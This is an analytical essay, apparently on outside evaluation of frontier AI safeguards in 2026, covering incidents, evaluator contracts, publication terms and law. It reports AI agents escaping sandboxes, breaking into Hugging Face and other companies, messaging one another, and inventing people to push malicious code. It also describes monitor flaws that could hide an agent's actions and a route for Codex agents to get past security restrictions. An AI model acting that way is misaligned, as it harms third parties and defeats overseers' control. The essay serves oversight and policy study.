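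OpenAI ran the most damaging of these tests internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI left out the cyber classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviews of actions that protect its products. It was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests either.

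The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. They found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software to the sandbox, and used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code in 41 of the worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

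OpenAI's staff had several warnings. One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed cyber tests two days later. It detected the later intrusion into its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The company believes its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

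Afterwards, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure with and without ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. Adding them could reduce these attempts more than a hundredfold. This is one of the few figures OpenAI has published on what particular safeguards contribute, but it combines the effects of two safeguards and comes from a test that the company designed after the incident. It still suggests that the product's ordinary instructions do much to prevent harmful actions, as well as keeping answers polite, and that removing them to test a model's abilities can create a serious risk.

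Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' behaviour in a 91-page report. OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review therefore left out the warnings in May and June and the detection on 19 July, which matter most for judging OpenAI's containment.

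#### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs out of 141,006, four of which affected the same organisation. The earliest incident was in April.

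*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the tests were supposed to use isolated, fictional targets. The evaluation company Irregular ran an environment used in the tests, according to *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (Help Net Security, 2026). A configuration error had left internet access open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, not an attempt by the models to escape, according to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026).

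#### UK AISI's open internet connection

In UK AISI's 122 runs with the classifiers off, the agents could reach the internet without escaping or finding a mistake. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had opened the connection so that the agents could download tools. Agents took unauthorised actions in ten runs, nine of Mythos 5's 43 and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. A general security alert on 28 July revealed the activity, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

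| Who ran the test | How agents reached the internet | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in an internal service | 11 days from the renewed access on 8 July |
| Anthropic, using Irregular's environment | A connection left open by mistake | About three months for the earliest case |
| UK AISI | A connection left open deliberately | Three days |

#### Outside access or poor containment?

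The worst of these incidents involved no outside tester, and the government institute, AISI, noticed its problem sooner than either developer noticed theirs. Three cases are too few to conclude that outsiders are generally safer, especially as AISI was partly lucky, but they make it hard to argue that an unprotected model is safe if it stays with the company that built it.

It is still reasonable to argue against giving such models to more organisations, since each one is another place where containment can fail. AISI admits that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Willison was surprised that the institute had no network restrictions, and thought the attacks were entirely unsurprising given that it had also disabled the classifiers. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a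 second independent tester reported further cases on the same day as AISI.

Anthropic's case is the best evidence that involving another organisation can itself add risk. When two organisations share a test, each may assume that the other has closed the internet connection. Their contract should name who is responsible for closing it, and someone should try to reach an outside address from the test environment before the first run.

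Many interaction studies don't need agents. To measure how refusal training and an output classifier handle requests in a chat, a tester only needs the model to write text. The model can be tested without tools or an internet connection, so it can't break into another company's servers. The text may still be dangerous if it leaks, but the precautions for transcripts cover that risk.

A study of monitors for AI agents is riskier. The tester can switch off the safeguards she is studying but keep network isolation and a separate live monitor on in every arm of the experiment. This makes the results slightly harder to interpret, because when the live monitor stops a run, nobody sees what the agent would have done next. She should count stopped runs separately instead of treating them as successes for the safeguards under test. A simulated network would let more runs continue safely. The live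 monitor has to be independent of the monitors she switches off. OpenAI lists independent security controls among the lessons of its incident.

The choice of tasks also affects the risk. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, according to OpenAI. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without exceeding the intended scope. A tester can reduce this risk without adding safeguards by checking that each task has a permitted solution and letting the agent give up.

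### Who learns what, and when

As soon as a study ends, the developer needs the full results, including the prompts that worked, the safeguards' scores and the settings for each arm. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require testers to report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. A regulator should also get the full results so it can check the developer's account and compare companies, though it may not need the working prompts unless it plans to repeat the attacks, and every extra copy could leak.

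The public needs to know how much protection would remain if one layer failed. A tester could publish this without revealing which layer is weakest. For the first invented stack, whose two layers back each other up, the tester could report that losing either layer would raise the failure rate from 8% to at most 20%. For the second, whose classifier does nothing, the maximum would be 80%.

Publishing only the interaction would be less helpful, because a customer couldn't tell the second stack from one in which two useful layers worked independently.

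The worst-case figure still gives attackers a hint. If it is 80%, they know that getting past one particular layer may be enough, and with only two layers they have an even chance of guessing which. With seven layers, the hint helps them less. A bad result is therefore a good reason to delay publication until the developer has made repairs. But if developers published good results at once and delayed bad ones, attackers could infer from a missing report that something was wrong, so the same delay should apply to every study.

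Security researchers already release information in stages, and so did the organisations involved in the 2026 incidents. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of the compromised software service about the flaw that agents had exploited in June. On 21 July, it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, then added an update on 29 July and published its full findings on 26 August (OpenAI, 2026). AISI notified the code-hosting company GitHub before publishing its report, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind.

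Weaknesses in how the layers interact are harder to repair than most software flaws. A developer can often block a single jailbreak quickly, but if the model and the classifier miss the same requests, it may have to retrain one of them. A promise to publish "after repair" could therefore delay the report indefinitely. A fixed deadline for publication would prevent this, and 90 days is common for software flaws. The developer could ask for a short extension if it showed that a repair was under way.

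The tester should also rerun the same test arms after the repair and publish both sets of results, since a report on the old stack alone would describe a product that customers no longer use. To do this, she needs an account that still works, safeguards she can still switch off, and a publication date that both sides agreed on before anyone knew the results.

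## Who sets the terms of testing and publication

Few testers can insist on terms like these. Outsiders have mostly needed a developer's agreement to examine commercial safeguards from the inside, and the developer usually had a say in what they published. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised evaluators far more freedom, then spent weeks negotiating what the promise meant.

### What the companies promised

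On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei also wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

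An employee's access depends on their job. An engineer who maintains Astra's classifiers can presumably switch one off in a test environment, read its scores and ask a colleague how he chose the threshold, but someone in sales can't. METR was more specific in October, proposing that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the access of an employee who studies similar questions, including training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). By that standard, someone studying how safeguards interact would get the same access as the safeguards team, which ought to be enough for a four-arm study.

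Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) identifies it as Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty will attack the models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intended) and test their safeguards. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's, but says no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

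On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the developer time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. OpenAI also wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing starts.

A week later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It is one page long and sets no method for these reviews, so a company could arguably keep its promise by paying an auditor to read its safety documents, without giving the auditor access to the model.

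### The November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on 16 November, announced pilot agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR and Apollo Research had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

The table sets their terms beside Faculty's. Most of the details come from announcements by OpenAI and Apollo that thezvi quotes at length.

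| Assessor | What it examines | Duration | What the developer opens | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Part of a five-year investment | Access "comparable to an employee's", with details unsettled in September | Unsettled in September |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence |
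| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, with a second assessment under discussion | Checkpoints, records of the model's actions, monitoring records | Subject to OpenAI's general protocols |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, then about eight more in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
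| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training runs, through the model's internal activity | A continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.)

No announced list of access includes a separate switch for each safeguard. Faculty could get such switches, since its remit covers safeguards and an Anthropic engineer could presumably use them. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce the tools they need for independent testing, which might include switches if OpenAI agreed that a particular test required them. Goodfire could probably examine the probes that read a model's internal activity, but its job is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

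The scope of the OpenAI agreements is a bigger limitation. OpenAI writes that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". That leaves out most of the safeguards that apply to customers, including the biology and cyber classifiers and the account bans. The four new assessors can therefore learn less about how the misuse safeguards work together than UK AISI could in its 2025 tests, for which OpenAI switched some of those safeguards off.

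METR might still be able to measure one kind of interaction. It will receive the monitoring records and records of what the model did as an agent in the training run. If OpenAI ran several monitors and logged their verdicts separately, METR could pick out the actions it considers misaligned and count how many each monitor missed and how many they all missed.

Apollo's assessment raises a similar question about OpenAI's safety argument. Apollo will check four claims:

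- that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developer's controls;
- that strong tests and attacks don't bring out subversion;
- that models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The last claim is a backup in case one of the others is wrong. But if training had rewarded the model for hiding its intentions, the model would be more likely to subvert its controls and its reasoning would be harder to detect, so the main protection and the backup would fail together. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Apollo would have to compare the two reports to find a fault like this.

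### A monitor examined from inside

Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had already tried embedded evaluation at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August they worked on site with OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some of its technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and their company-issued computers never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

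They found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. They also found a way for Codex agents to get past security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though they hadn't checked the fixes.

This is good evidence for the value of deep access to a single safeguard. A customer can't see the internal monitor or its code, so black-box testing of ChatGPT would not have found the first flaw. It's weaker evidence about how safeguards interact, because an agent that escaped the monitor might still have run into network restrictions or a suspicious employee, and the published account gives no estimate of how often those would have stopped it.

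OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the two evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

### Who controls the report

OpenAI's rules on publication were restrictive at first and have since loosened. In 2025, OpenAI required its approval to publish results from pre-release tests and had the final say on what its system cards included, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).

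Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, whose readers couldn't learn what was missing.

Embedded evaluators had to negotiate over what they could publish. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication. As late as 5 October, both were asking for strict editorial control. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

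Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports until they had a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would remove confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

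The replies resolve only part of the disagreement. Reuters' sources were anonymous and described talks that were changing by the day, so Anthropic may well be right about its later position. But a right to approve new firms' reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase about editorial control, and Faculty may count as a new firm. OpenAI's position does not specify who decides what is confidential. A contract that Reuters saw lets a developer bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without its consent. Another person familiar with past dealings said that the information companies regard as vital intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

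This overlap would affect an interaction study. Suppose Apollo's terms applied to someone who had tested the first invented stack. She could publish her conclusion that the two safeguards largely cover the same requests. But if OpenAI treated the four failure rates as confidential evidence, readers couldn't recalculate the interaction as a difference instead of a ratio, or see that the failure rate would still be only 0.20 without the classifier. A customer could reasonably take her conclusion as bad news, although the shared coverage protects him when one layer fails. She could explain that the missing rates limit what readers can check, but that wouldn't tell them which reading is right.

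The terms on conversations would cause less trouble. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Someone running the four-arm study would mostly work from logs, and could use them to confirm that the classifier was off without relying on an engineer's word. Conversations matter more for account enforcement, where much of the safeguard is staff deciding what to do about a suspicious customer.

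Even a developer that asks for few changes can influence a report, and an evaluator with full control of the text can still soften it to be invited back. OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, but said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

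### How far the terms fall short

thezvi welcomed the November agreements and considered the four organisations good choices, but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's. The engagements are short, and OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In a footnote, OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

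Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This hardly matters for running a four-arm experiment, but it could matter a lot for deciding which experiment to run, because engineers may have complained to one another for months that two classifiers miss the same requests. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the evaluation that later reached Hugging Face didn't need to stop, which is the kind of judgement people make in messages rather than in formal documents.

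Even if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo first, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can also withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. It accepted that it couldn't hide data just because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

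OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI's protocols also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

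These are fair points about a pilot, but they don't make the access employee-like, and OpenAI hasn't shown that it is. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the assessments to the White House accord. The accord asks for much less than Altman's pledge, and thezvi took the pledge's omission as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from it. Some of the harsher criticism needs discounting because of its source. Mother Jones argues that the assessments aren't truly independent, but its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine discloses.

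### The three dismissals

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety.

All three think the November terms are a retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access the same week as the dismissal. Balesni asked colleagues why those talks were happening at all, given Altman's public commitment, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

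Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were justified. A company is entitled to enforce reasonable rules on confidential information, and people it has dismissed may judge it harshly. thezvi also leaves the question open, but worries about the effect on other employees. An engineer who knows that a classifier is weak now has to consider whether the company will treat telling an assessor as a breach. Clear written rules on what employees may tell an assessor, with protection for those who follow them, would help whether or not the three were fairly dismissed.

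### Independence and money

On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Faculty, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. The letter later passed 200 signatures. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories wrote that a frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. They also asked for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation.

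Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which those conditions allow as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results. The condition on other business is a problem because, in December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to sell Claude-based services to large companies, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty found that Fable's classifiers added almost no protection, its parent company would be trying to sell the same model at the same time. NPR reported that neither company's press release on the evaluation mentioned this conflict.

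Faculty may still do good work, but a favourable report from it will persuade fewer people than the same report from an evaluator with no commercial interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people trust what they report.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it gets free use of their products and access to unreleased models. It has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It shares an office building with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

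METR's independence has another limit. METR wasn't paid for its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work seems a reasonable way to improve a monitor, but a customer shouldn't count it as an independent check.

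Stricter rules could leave developers with very few evaluators to hire. Andrew Freedman, who leads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. People with the right skills have usually worked with the companies or know someone who does. To prevent leaks, the developers discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a rule might have forced METR to choose between two companies that autumn, when it was looking into Anthropic's security incidents and had also agreed to assess OpenAI's training run.

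Anthropic wants the money for evaluators to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Each developer could pay into a fund, for example in proportion to its revenue, and someone other than the developer could assign the evaluators. A disappointed developer then couldn't punish an evaluator by ending its contract, but it could still restrict access unless a rule prevented that.

### What the law reaches

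The European Union has the most direct power. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, either to check whether a company complies when its documents leave that unclear or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a company that refuses. These powers have applied since August 2026.

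Article 92 of the EU AI Act refers to access to "the model", which may not cover an output classifier, since that is a separate program. The Commission could argue that a classifier is one of the technical means it needs, or that nobody can assess a systemic risk without testing the safeguards that contain it. A developer could answer that the Act distinguishes models from the products built around them. Refusal training is part of the model on any reading, so an inspector's right to test it is clearer than the right to switch off the classifier.

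The Act doesn't oblige developers to hire outside evaluators. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The code's 20 business days and its access to the least protected version would help with an interaction study, but it doesn't call for access to partly protected versions.

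US state law has focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes an explanation of how they use third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

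Evaluators' contracts could usefully borrow SB 53's rule on redactions. A developer may cut trade secrets or security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. METR and Redwood had less freedom than that to explain the cuts in the summary of their summer pilot. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

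| Rule | What it reaches | Who picks and pays the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Documents, the model and source code; separate safeguards are arguable | The Commission picks, and presumably pays |
| EU code of practice | Documents and the model, including its least protected version | The developer picks, and the parties settle payment |
| California SB 53 | Documents | The developer, if it uses an assessor |
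| New York RAISE Act | Documents | The developer, if it uses an assessor |

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 proposed a state register of auditors, with rules on their conduct. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Developers could choose which body to apply to, so the certifiers might compete by being lenient. Neither bill was about giving testers control over particular safeguards.

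Investigators can also force a company to hand over documents after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into several developers. Such cases could reveal internal test results that no evaluator was allowed to publish, but probably years later, when the models are no longer in use.

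### Should the law require access?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported around the start of October that no such laws existed.

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, then received four, too few for anyone to run an adaptive attack on every combination of safeguards. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice and expects this to get worse.

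METR and Redwood's admission about their Hugging Face report is a stronger argument. They are two of the most respected evaluators and didn't depend on a fee, yet the fear of losing future access still affected what they wrote. If developers had to let evaluators in, evaluators could write without that fear. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access.

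One advantage of voluntary access is that it can adapt quickly. OpenAI built custom configurations for UK AISI in response to what the testers found, whereas a company doing only what a statute required might have stopped at the configuration its lawyers had approved. METR and Redwood's investigation grew from a planned two days to six because OpenAI let them return after they reported gaps in the data. A company obliged to give them exactly two days might not have let them return.

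The main argument against setting access rules now is that nobody knows which rules to write. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers can't yet evaluate even simple AI systems well, and that every step from a single model to a system of several agents makes the results noisier. A law written around classifiers could be out of date within a few years. Article 92, which became law in 2024, already has this problem, because its drafters wrote about access to a model and much of the protection now sits outside the model. A legal minimum can also become the most that anyone offers. If a statute required access to a helpful-only model and nothing more, a developer could provide one and refuse to switch off any filters.

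That argument applies mainly to technical access. Lawmakers don't need better evaluation science to set a notice period, require that reports mention redactions, or bar companies from punishing employees who answer an assessor's questions. Financial auditors have worked under comparable rules on conflicts of interest for decades. A legislature could enact such rules now and let a standards body decide what technical access each kind of study requires, with the body revising those requirements every year or so.

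In the meantime, a legislature could require developers to give outside testers the same technical access as their own evaluators, as Apollo Research proposes. Such a rule would stay current as safeguards change, because the developer's own practice defines it. But it wouldn't let outsiders switch off safeguards one at a time if the developer's staff had never done so, and a company worried about what outsiders might find would have a new reason not to start.
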